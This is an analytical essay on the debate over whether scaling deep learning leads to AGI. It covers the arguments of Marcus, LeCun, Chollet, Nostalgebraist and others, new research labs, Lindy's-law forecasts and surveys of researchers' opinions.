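The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2022 that people acquire these abilities gradually too. He asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used to test GPT-3, and the child got 73 percent right, compared with GPT-3's 63 percent. Five-year-olds reason worse than adults, but nobody thinks they are missing a part of the brain. Alexander suspected that reasoning grows out of ordinary pattern matching as a brain gets larger and sees more. That would help explain how humans came to reason so much better than chimpanzees in only a few million years, which is too short a time for evolution to produce a fundamentally new design. He had tested only one child, and he was only about 50 percent confident in this account. But his objection to Marcus didn't depend on it, because if each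 larger model fails less often than the last, the remaining failures are consistent with either view.

Later research has weakened the claim that compositionality needs separate symbolic machinery. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the field, describes how researchers can give networks this ability, either by building helpful assumptions into the architecture or by training a network on so many tasks that it learns how to learn. The review presents findings that pretraining a language model can work in the second way.

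LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a related objection, that a network can learn to manipulate symbols without anyone building in the rules. Marcus answered in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that whether a system uses symbols is a separate question from how it came to use them. The distinction is fair, but it makes his position much harder to test, because if a network that teaches itself algebra counts as a hybrid, scaling alone might produce one.

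OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built around Chollet's tests, reported that the model explored unfamiliar game-like environments by writing itself compact notes on their state and controls. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product was building symbolic models of a world. He added that the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. De Freitas could cite the model's notes as support for his remark that networks can make their own symbols.

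Marcus has been more modest about hybrids than his 2022 essays suggest. He told Communications of the ACM that combining neural and symbolic approaches would be a good idea but would not be enough to produce a system that observes something and builds a structured account of how it works. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus still argue against "scaling is all you need" and say that large models have persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. In December 2026 Marcus told a technology summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026), a forecast that will be easy to check if people can agree on what AGI is.

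In a post later in 2022, Marcus also suggested that scaling might run out because there might not be enough text or computing power, or because some important tasks might not improve with size. For the last possibility, he cited a test of implied meaning. For example, if someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?", the answer "I wore gloves" means no. The best model scored 80.6 percent, and for most models size made hardly any difference. Only this last possibility bears on whether current methods lack something essential, because a shortage of text or computing power could stop scaling without showing that symbols are the remedy.

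### LeCun's missing concepts

LeCun's post of 17 May 2022 was a numbered list that began at zero. *Human Level AI* (2022) reproduces it in full, and in slightly shortened form it runs:

0. There is no such thing as AGI, because even humans are specialised. "Human-level AI" may be a useful goal.
1. Researchers are making some progress towards it.
2. Scaling up helps, and is "necessary but not sufficient".
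3. Some fundamental concepts are still missing.
4. Some of them may be close, such as a more general form of self-supervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled).
5. Nobody knows how many are missing.
6. So nobody can predict how long human-level AI will take.

LeCun thought the new concepts had to let machines learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, and learn to predict what their own actions will change. Machines should also cope with a world that is largely unpredictable, and be able to plan, including by breaking a complicated task into smaller ones. He wanted all of this to work with gradient-based learning, the usual way of training a neural network. In *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (2022), the researcher Choe agreed with nearly everything except that last condition, pointing out that evolution produced intelligence and that evolutionary methods of learning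 don't need gradients.

A month later LeCun proposed a design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design combines a configurable model of the world with built-in motivation, according to the paper's abstract, which Benzon reprints in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Choe (2022) explains in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* that every module is differentiable, so training can pass corrections back through the whole system.

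The most original part is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In a video of a tree in the wind, no model can predict where every leaf will be a second later, and a model that must generate the next frame will use much of its capacity on the leaves. A JEPA converts the present frame into a list of numbers, converts the later frame into another list, and learns to predict the second list from the first. Because it doesn't have to generate the frame, it can leave out the leaves and keep the fact that the tree is still there. Training has to prevent the network from giving every scene the same list, which would make its predictions perfect without it learning anything.

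Such a world model is useful when a machine has to plan. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* uses the example of a machine that has to drive in a nail without a hammer. One module configures the others for the task, so that the perception module searches for heavy, solid objects. Another proposes actions, the world model predicts what each would lead to, and a cost module checks whether the object is near enough and easy enough to hold. The design also has a fast mode, which goes straight from perception to action.

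LeCun admitted in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* that the paper was a sketch, comparing it to saying that people need to build rockets and giving the basic principles without the details. He and Browning made the much bolder claim, quoted by Marcus, that a machine that learns only from text would never come close to human intelligence, even if its training went on "until the heat death of the universe". That claim already didn't apply to Gato, which had also learned from images and robot data.

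Marcus complained that LeCun had taken up his ideas without crediting him. By then, both agreed that deep learning was necessary but not sufficient, and that machines needed models of the world and common sense. They still disagreed about how machines should get the ability to reason. LeCun wanted machines to learn it through training, while Marcus was happy for people to build some of it in.

LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which according to Transformer raised over $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) concedes that generative training has been astonishingly successful for language, but says that it works badly on data from cameras and other sensors because so much of that data is unpredictable. By July 2026 LeCun was calling large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). That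 goes further than his 2022 post, though it is compatible with believing that whatever replaces language models will need scale.

The best result for his approach comes from his old team at Meta. *AMI not AGI?* quotes the team's summary of V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a huge quantity of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and put down objects, although the team had collected no data from those robots. The model needed impressively little robot data, but this is still far from being able to break a complicated task into parts, and Transformer describes planning with world models as still limited to fairly short, specific jobs.

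It is also unclear whether world models need a new architecture. The publication Transformer describes a small GPT-style network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity came to represent the board. Another team trained transformers on driving directions in New York until their predictions were nearly perfect, but found that the map they had learned was full of impossible streets. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a world model, but excellent predictions don't guarantee a good one. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models, told Transformer that today's general-purpose ones are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They will need far more data to get much better, so even this alternative to scaling language models depends on scale.

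### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had raised a more basic objection in 2019. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs a task. Two chess players might reach the same rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, but the first learned far more from each game. A measure of intelligence should therefore, roughly, divide the skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks by the experience and built-in knowledge it needed to gain it. A developer can increase a system's skill by supplying more of either, so on this view a rising test score alone is weak evidence of greater intelligence.

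Chollet designed puzzles called ARC to measure the difference. The solver sees a few examples of small coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, and must apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet also came to think that enthusiasm for language models was doing harm. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years".

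Deciding what counts as experience is difficult. GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a handful of examples, but it no longer looks efficient if the 300 billion tokens it had already seen also count. Amodei would compare some of that training to human evolution, which nobody counts when measuring how fast a child learns. If he is right, large models score much better on Chollet's measure.

Recent scores have made the simple form of the objection harder to maintain. According to ARC Prize figures that Marcus reproduces, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version with interactive environments, and 99 percent with a different software interface. It beat human performance on 96 percent of the levels. The model can clearly solve puzzles it hasn't seen, but the scores don't show how much practice on similar puzzles it needed first. Marcus noted that OpenAI had disclosed little about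 how the system works.

### Nostalgebraist's fourth step

Nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples of text by language models, and thought most people were either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough. *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It could fall all the way to the true randomness of text, where no pattern remains to learn.
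3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities, because text includes mathematics textbooks and arguments between leading economists.
4. Models get smarter fast enough, as loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. The argument matters a great deal if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times as much compute, but not at all if it takes 10<sup>100</sup> times as much. The abilities people want might even depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure. Branwen had shared this worry but decided that GPT-3 had settled it, because it was plainly smarter than GPT-2.

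Nostalgebraist wasn't convinced that anyone had shown this. On most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, prompted GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do much more than prompting revealed, or the extra size had added very little. A prompt tests both whether the model can work out the task and whether it can do it. Larger models improve at both, so prompting can underestimate a model's ability and still exaggerate how much it gained from size.

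The sceptics therefore predicted that larger models would make the same mistakes less often but gain no fundamentally new strengths. The models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and their abstract reasoning would achieve little.

Janus, another pseudonymous writer, replied that steady improvement on each step of a task can produce a sudden improvement on the whole. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time will succeed about 3 times in 100,000 (0.9<sup>100</sup>). At 99 percent per token it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 90 percent. Nostalgebraist hadn't considered this, but pointed out that ordinary writing also takes many steps and had improved smoothly. The sudden improvement appears only while accuracy per step is rising through a certain range.

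Janus agreed that prompts were a poor measure of ability. Given a plain instruction, GPT-3 sorted a list of five whole numbers correctly 28 percent of the time. When the request looked like documentation for the programming language Python, GPT-3 succeeded 76 percent of the time, although the new wording added no information about how to sort.

Nostalgebraist published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, with added corrections. Other researchers had already found a fairer way to test GPT-style models. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, also showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, which the draft had said almost never happened.

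The forecast about reasoning has not held up well. Transformer reports that by 2026 language models could carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight. The same article attributes much of the recent improvement in reasoning and coding to reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. Nostalgebraist doubted how much lower loss would achieve by itself, and that has become hard to judge now that the leading models also learn in other ways.

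### Shanahan, Bengio and Bender

Murray Shanahan, a colleague of de Freitas at DeepMind, made a narrower point. In a remark that Marcus quotes, he wrote that he saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation. This was a sound judgement of Gato's results, because the model came in only three sizes and its transfer to new tasks was patchy. The remark was still consistent with expecting scaling to work.

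A post on the website of Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, takes a position between the camps. As its title indicates, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* gives scaling a role, but it argues that scale is unlikely to make models reliable unless researchers also add inductive biases, which are assumptions in a model's design that steer what it learns. It cites a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse, many of them involving reasoning.

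Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues are often listed among scaling's critics, but they were mainly asking whether developers should build larger models, not what larger models would be able to do. In their 2021 paper, which Marcus cited in Nautilus, they asked whether language models can be too big. They worried about environmental damage, about training data too large for anyone to examine, and about readers finding meaning in text from a system that meant nothing by it. They also made a claim about understanding by calling such models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Transformer judges has long been outdated, given the complex representations inside today's models. Someone who expected scaling to lead straight to AGI could share all their practical worries, and might worry more.

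### The companies founded on these doubts

Like LeCun, David Silver is a sceptic with a company. He led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, he argues that language models can't reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have already written. His alternative is agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, in Europe's largest first round of venture funding ever, but it still had no product in September.

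Silver's best evidence is his own earlier work on AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program without studying any human games. But unlike most human work, chess has a perfect simulator and a clear winner. His criticism also fits models that only imitate text better than it fits the models of 2026, which practise on mathematics and programming problems and learn from their own successes. Silver can fairly reply that these models still get most of their knowledge from human writing. He isn't a sceptic about scale, however. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Silver's company has chosen Google Cloud to supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

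Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, launched Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that they hope to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, as a brain does. They seem to disagree with Silver about simulation. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the real world. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks researchers can completely solve catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

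The neurosymbolic companies are much smaller. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, raised $13.5 million for Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic procedures to propose scientific ideas. Cao told Transformer that a language model is like a dense net. More data makes the mesh finer, but he thinks some holes always remain and truly new concepts slip through them. The company's main example was a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When two of Transformer's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something they thought looked similar, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic part was needed.

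Thore Graepel, a co-creator of AlphaGo, founded Metis Reasoning in London in October 2026. Constantin's *Metis Reasoning* (2026) quotes a co-founder of the company as saying that the arguments models come up with "basically can't be trusted", a complaint Marcus had been making for years.

| Sceptic | What was missing | Does deep learning stay? | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
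| Marcus | Explicit symbols, rules and models of the world | Yes, as part of a hybrid | A network without symbolic parts that reasons reliably in unfamiliar situations |
| LeCun | World models learned by observation, and planning with them | Yes, including gradient-based training | A scaled-up language model that predicts and plans in the physical world as well as a person |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Yes, with other methods | Large models that master new tasks with as little practice as people need |
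| Nostalgebraist | Possibly nothing, but the gains might come too slowly | Yes | New kinds of ability from each affordable increase in scale |
| Shanahan | Evidence of human-level generalisation in Gato | He didn't address it | Larger versions of Gato that transfer broadly to new tasks |
| Bengio's website | Inductive biases for reasoning | Yes | Reliable reasoning from scale without them |
| Silver | Learning from experience instead of human text | Yes | Language models that discover things well beyond their human sources |
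| Bender and colleagues | A different question: whether the costs are acceptable | They didn't address it | Evidence that the harms are small or avoidable |

The criterion in Marcus's row of the table is the hardest to apply, because he and his critics disagree about whether symbols that a network develops on its own count as a symbolic component.

### Would a missing paradigm make AGI distant?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander disputed the common inference that AGI is a long way off because language models lack something. He granted, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs an idea as important as the transformer, and asked how long such an idea would take to arrive.

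He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about as long again. To turn this into a formula, suppose that the present is a random moment in the gap between one breakthrough and the next. Let *u* be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The whole gap then lasts *T*/*u* years. The remaining wait is longer than *t* years if the whole gap is longer than *T* + *t*, which happens when *u* is less than *T*/(*T* + *t*). So:

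P(wait > *t*) = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula puts the chance of waiting more than *t* years for an equally important idea at 9/(9 + *t*). That gives a median wait of nine years and a 25 percent chance that the idea arrives within three. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, and there is a 25 percent chance that it arrives within a little over five. People who think language models are enough expect AGI to take about the same three to five years. The formula also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer, and a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 81.

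The formula depends entirely on the assumption that the present is a typical moment. It is hard to test against history because, in any completed gap, its median guess is too short in the first half and too long in the second, so it errs equally often in each direction however long the gap was. The errors can be large. Alexander's list of landmarks goes from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1976 would have expected to wait nine more years, but would have waited 34.

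The wait could differ from what the rule suggests if 2026 is unusual. Alexander thinks it may be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI systems may soon contribute too. He also argues that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving, which should lengthen the wait. But investors have given LeCun and Silver billions, which suggests this second effect is limited.

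If ideas of this importance instead arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the time since the last one does not affect the chance of another. With an average gap of nine years, the chance of a new one within three years is 1 − *e*<sup>−3/9</sup>, or 28 percent, close to Alexander's figure. His list contains gaps of 43 years before modern deep learning and 7 years between that and the transformer. Those two gaps average 25 years, which lowers the chance to 11 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which past ideas count as equally important.

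It also depends on how many ideas are missing, which LeCun said nobody knew. If AGI needs two, one after the other, the nine-year average gives only a 4 or 5 percent chance that both arrive within three years. Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't show that AGI is distant, but his three-year figure is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look.

The missing idea might also come from a language model. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to the publication Transformer that a scaled-up model might be unable to keep learning as people do but still be good enough at research to invent a method for doing so. He doubted that this would happen soon. If it did, LeCun would have been right that scaling wasn't sufficient, though de Freitas would still have had good reason to scale.

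## How each side was caricatured, and what surveys found

By the summer of 2022 the two camps agreed on more than they appeared to. De Freitas had called for research on memory and data, and LeCun had written that scaling was necessary. Yet people on each side often argued against a cruder version of the other's view. Sceptics portrayed advocates as believing that stacking more layers on a network would be enough, and advocates portrayed sceptics as believing that deep learning had failed.

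### "Scaling-Uber-Alles"

Marcus gave de Freitas's position this name in May 2022 (*über alles* is German for "above everything") and immediately admitted that it was "not entirely fair". But a few paragraphs later he called the rest of the thread "a pure statement" of the same view.

Marcus's complaint was narrower than the name suggested. He wanted AI researchers to learn from how people think, and nothing on de Freitas's list, except perhaps "smarter memory", drew on cognitive psychology, linguistics or philosophy. Marcus called the current fashion "Alt Intelligence", meaning the use of enormous amounts of data as a substitute for intelligence. So he and de Freitas disagreed about where new ideas should come from. More research on memory and data would not have satisfied Marcus, but the name made it sound as if de Freitas wanted no more research at all.

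Marcus had ended his essay by quoting Shanahan to show that DeepMind was divided. A few months later, The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree* dropped that qualification and presented the label as DeepMind's approach. It also asked whether scaling up Gato would lead to AGI or whether Gato was just running many mediocre specialist models in parallel. Gato's mixed results on new tasks supported neither answer.

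By 2025 Marcus had dropped the qualification too. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), a commentary for Fortune, he described the idea that AGI would come "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (graphics chips), and wrote that de Freitas had been sure of it. He supported this with a quotation from the thread, but replaced everything after "bigger, safer, compute efficient" with "[etc]". The omitted text included memory, more modalities and "INNOVATIVE DATA", the items that most obviously require more than chips. He also called "scale is all you need" the movement's motto and mentioned that the T-shirts were still on sale, though they had begun at least partly as a joke.

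The same thing happened in academic writing. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours systems of AI agents as a route to AGI, lists "Monolithic scaling is enough for AGI" as an opposing view and attributes it to DeepMind. It cites a sentence from the Gato paper, which says that scaling could produce an agent "capable on a large number of tasks" and easy to adapt to more. The quoted words don't mention AGI. *Position* also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Someone could believe that and still expect the remaining parts to need new methods.

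### "Hitting a wall"

The title of Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, helped give sceptics the opposite reputation, but the essay itself was more careful. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may" already be running into the limits of scaling and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. He also thought that learning from data was plainly better for some jobs, such as spell-checking. Old spell-checkers relied on hand-written rules about the mistakes people make. With enough data, a program can instead learn from how people correct themselves, for example when many of them search for "teh book" and then for "the book". Marcus wanted to use both methods, and compared general AI to stainless steel, which is better than any of its ingredients. He wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years.

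Some of the misunderstanding was Gary Marcus's own fault. He titled his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", although he was arguing that deep learning would hit one without symbols. He opened with Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, and pointed out that six years later AI had not replaced a single one. He also predicted that deep learning would be "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI. He wasn't especially generous to his opponents, and attributed their hopes of doing without symbols more to "a sort of historical grudge" than to science.

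Some of the best-known replies were jokes that did not address the argument. In the Fortune commentary, Marcus quotes LeCun as saying that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either, and Altman as asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Yet LeCun wrote in a May 2022 thread that scaling was not sufficient, which was much of what Marcus was claiming. In late 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared scaling laws to Moore's law, as Marcus had in the essay, and said that some scepticism was good.

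The meaning of "wall" has also changed. In Marcus's original essay, in March 2022, it meant possible diminishing returns. In June, he defined it in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* as the things that don't improve with scale. He later told Communications of the ACM that the original essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. Rapid progress since 2022 counts heavily against the first version. The second is true if even one task doesn't improve with scale, and the third could be true even if larger models keep improving for another decade. People who disagree about whether events have refuted Marcus may mean different things by "wall".

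In the June essay, a reply to Alexander, Marcus made the debate's clearest complaint about a straw man. He said Alexander had attributed to him the claim that GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end, when he weighs evidence and had never claimed proof. He had called GPT-2 "a triumph for empiricism" as well as a sign that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. The complaint was fair, and Alexander's essay now says "provide evidence" where Marcus quoted "prove". But the correction doesn't affect Alexander's main objection, that failures don't count against scaling if they grow rarer with each model.

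Marcus also objected that Alexander made him look like a lone voice, and named ten other critics. The list supports him less than it seems to, because not all of the criticism was about the models' abilities. Judea Pearl, who works on causation, and Dieuwke Hupkes, who had been exposing limits in how language models generalise, did doubt what the models could do. Abeba Birhane, however, criticised objectionable material in the training data, and one of Marcus's readers commented that a very intelligent system could have that fault too.

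Marcus and Alexander gave probabilities that were closer than their essays suggested. Marcus thought it 90 percent likely that AI needed a paradigm shift. Alexander had given a 40 percent chance that AGI would arrive without one, so he also thought a new paradigm more likely than not. They differed more on symbol manipulation. Marcus gave an 80 percent chance that it would be involved, and Alexander gave 34 percent.

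Some of the remaining disagreement was about terminology. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if a language model became one component of a larger system with a separate memory for symbolic statements, while De Freitas had listed smarter memory among the challenges of scaling.

### Engineering against science

In July 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a public British Parliamentary-style debate on the motion "Progress towards achieving AI will be mostly driven by engineering not science". Sella Nevo of Google, Maya Gupta of Didero and François Charton of Meta spoke for the motion. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University led the opposition, with Ida Momennejad of Microsoft, Pulkit Agrawal of MIT and Sujoy Ganguly of Unity Technologies. ICML promised live votes before and after the debate to see whether the speakers had changed anyone's mind, but Cho's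 account of the evening doesn't include a result.

In *My opening statement at the ICML 2022 Debate*, Cho (2022) granted that superb engineering had made recent large models possible. But he argued, with three examples, that such engineering would not be enough to reach a truly intelligent machine and had not been enough even to reach GPT-3. The organisers had assigned him his side, so the speech may not fully represent his own views.

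The first was next-word prediction, which Cho traced back to a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. IBM researchers revived it in the late 1980s for machine translation, and others later rebuilt it with neural networks, then recurrent networks, then attention. The theory also explains why loss is worth lowering. A model's average loss can't fall below the entropy of the text, which is the text's true randomness:

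average loss = entropy + the cost of the model's errors

For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 75 percent has a loss of about 0.42 bits when the coin lands heads and 2 bits when it lands tails, for an average of 1.21 bits. The extra 0.21 bits disappears only when the model's probabilities match the coin's.

Cho's second example was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the total through a simple function. For years the usual choice was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Training sends corrections backwards through the network and multiplies them at each layer by the slope of this curve. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so over ten layers the slopes alone would shrink a correction to less than a millionth of its size. A ReLU outputs zero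 for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged. Its slope is 1 when the total is positive, so it doesn't shrink the correction.

Two papers, from Toronto and Montreal, showed around 2010 that ReLUs were promising. In Toronto, Nair and Hinton derived the function as an approximation to infinitely many copies of a simple on-off unit, each with a different threshold. Neuroscientists had studied similar functions for decades. Cho acknowledged that engineers with an enormous budget might have found special settings that made the sigmoid work, but he suspected that the field would have given up first.

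His third example was the shortcut connection, which in its simplest form adds a layer's input *x* to its output *f*(*x*), giving *x* + *f*(*x*). The slope is then 1 + *f*′(*x*), so a correction can pass back through the layer even when *f*′(*x*) is close to zero. Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio had analysed vanishing corrections in the early 1990s. Researchers then spent decades trying remedies, and nearly every modern network, including the transformer, now has shortcut connections.

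An advocate of scaling could accept all of this history. Sutskever had said the right ideas already existed, and the last two items on Amodei's list, normalisation and conditioning, serve much the same purpose as ReLUs and shortcuts. Cho's examples are general methods of the kind Sutton wanted researchers to invent, and none of them builds in expert knowledge about language.

The disagreement starts with Cho's assurance that engineers would "very soon" face a choice that only science could settle. The history doesn't establish that. An advocate of scaling could reply that it began to work so well because scientists had already found all the necessary ideas. Researchers can measure how much later ideas have contributed compared with extra compute.

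The motion also depended on a distinction between science and engineering that is hard to draw. For example, if someone tries ten functions and keeps the one that trains fastest, either side could claim the result as its own.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language, in May and June 2022, during the argument over Gato. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The analysis covers only these 327, about 5 percent of the 6,323 people who met that condition.

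Respondents marked each statement on a four-point scale, with no neutral option. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent. To average the guesses, the team counted each one as the midpoint of its range.

The statement about scaling was very strong. Respondents were asked whether, given the compute and data "that could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of ..." would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17 percent agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47 percent would. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted agreement.

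| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses | 50% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| Some important problems will need strong inductive biases designed by experts | 51% | 12 to 19 points too low |
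| NLP researchers should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

This gap is evidence about how researchers see each other, not about whether scaling works. It suggests that many thought half their colleagues held a view that five in six rejected. A researcher with that impression might spend pages of a paper arguing against a position that most of its readers already reject.

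The 30-point gap probably exaggerates the misunderstanding because, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, people who are unsure tend to guess near 50 percent. The guess about neighbouring sciences was also wrong in that direction, by 29 points. The statements about linguistic structure and inductive bias are better evidence of a misunderstanding. About half of respondents agreed with them, so a tendency to guess 50 percent would have made the guesses accurate, but people guessed well below that. Researchers seem to have underestimated how many of their colleagues thought scale would need help. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses did slightly worse than those who were only slightly confident.

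The sample wasn't representative. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, and 58 percent were in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main association. Few were in China, India or Japan. More than a third had heard about the survey through Twitter. These biases could easily have shifted the 17 percent by several points. But the true figure for the whole group of 6,323 is unlikely to be 47 percent, because nearly half of the people who didn't answer would have to agree with the statement, almost three times the share among those who did.

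The wording is a bigger problem, because the statement about scaling covers practically "any" important problem, while the ones about linguistic structure and inductive bias cover only "some". This makes the first easier to reject than the other two. Even de Freitas could have disagreed with it. The 17 percent therefore measures support for something close to the caricature, and is weak evidence of how many people held the views that prominent advocates had defended.

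In the same survey, 57 percent agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI. Even if that group included everyone in the 17 percent, about 40 percent of respondents thought that large models were bringing AGI closer but that existing techniques wouldn't be enough, which is roughly what LeCun wrote in May 2022. The 40 percent figure is approximate because one statement is about AGI and the other about language problems, and because the percentages leave out people who gave no opinion.

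Michael and colleagues also looked for camps using principal component analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to go together. The most prominent set, which they labelled "Scaling Maximalism", explained only 11.7 percent of the variation between respondents. They warned against sorting researchers into a few opposing groups, such as pro-scale and anti-scale. They also thought some respondents might have answered partly to accept or reject a known camp. If so, some people may have rejected the statement about scaling because it sounded like a slogan.

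Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised the survey team, who thought the most-cited systems of 2022 already drew very little on such research.

The Decoder headed its report on the survey with the claim that "Scaling-Uber-Alles" doesn't work. An opinion poll can't show that, and the report also left out the survey's restriction to existing techniques.

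### The AAAI survey and later polls

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by 24 experienced researchers, including Brooks, together with a survey of its community. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

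It isn't clear how many people the 76 percent represents, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The 76 percent would be about 112 people if 31 percent of respondents answered the AGI questions, and 361 if everyone did. People who choose to answer questions on a topic may also have stronger views on it than those who skip them.

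Journalists reworded the finding, sometimes making it stronger. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76 percent of all 475 respondents doubted that scaling up large language models would lead to AGI. The Decoder made a similar claim in its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Replacing "current AI approaches" with "language models" is fairly harmless, because anyone who doubts that all current approaches together will scale to AGI should also doubt that one of them will. "Dead end" is a much stronger claim, because a method that is insufficient on its own can still be an essential part of whatever succeeds.

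IBM's *Beyond big models* reports that Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, and some other researchers think AGI will require combining deep learning with structured reasoning. The 76 percent figure doesn't support that view. LeCun doubts that scaling is enough but still relies on deep learning. De Freitas could also have answered "unlikely" if he took "scaling up current approaches" to exclude the research he was calling for.

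Marcus could find better support in AAAI's questions on reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent estimated that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. But "half" is hard to interpret, because there is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a system such as AlphaGo is symbolic.

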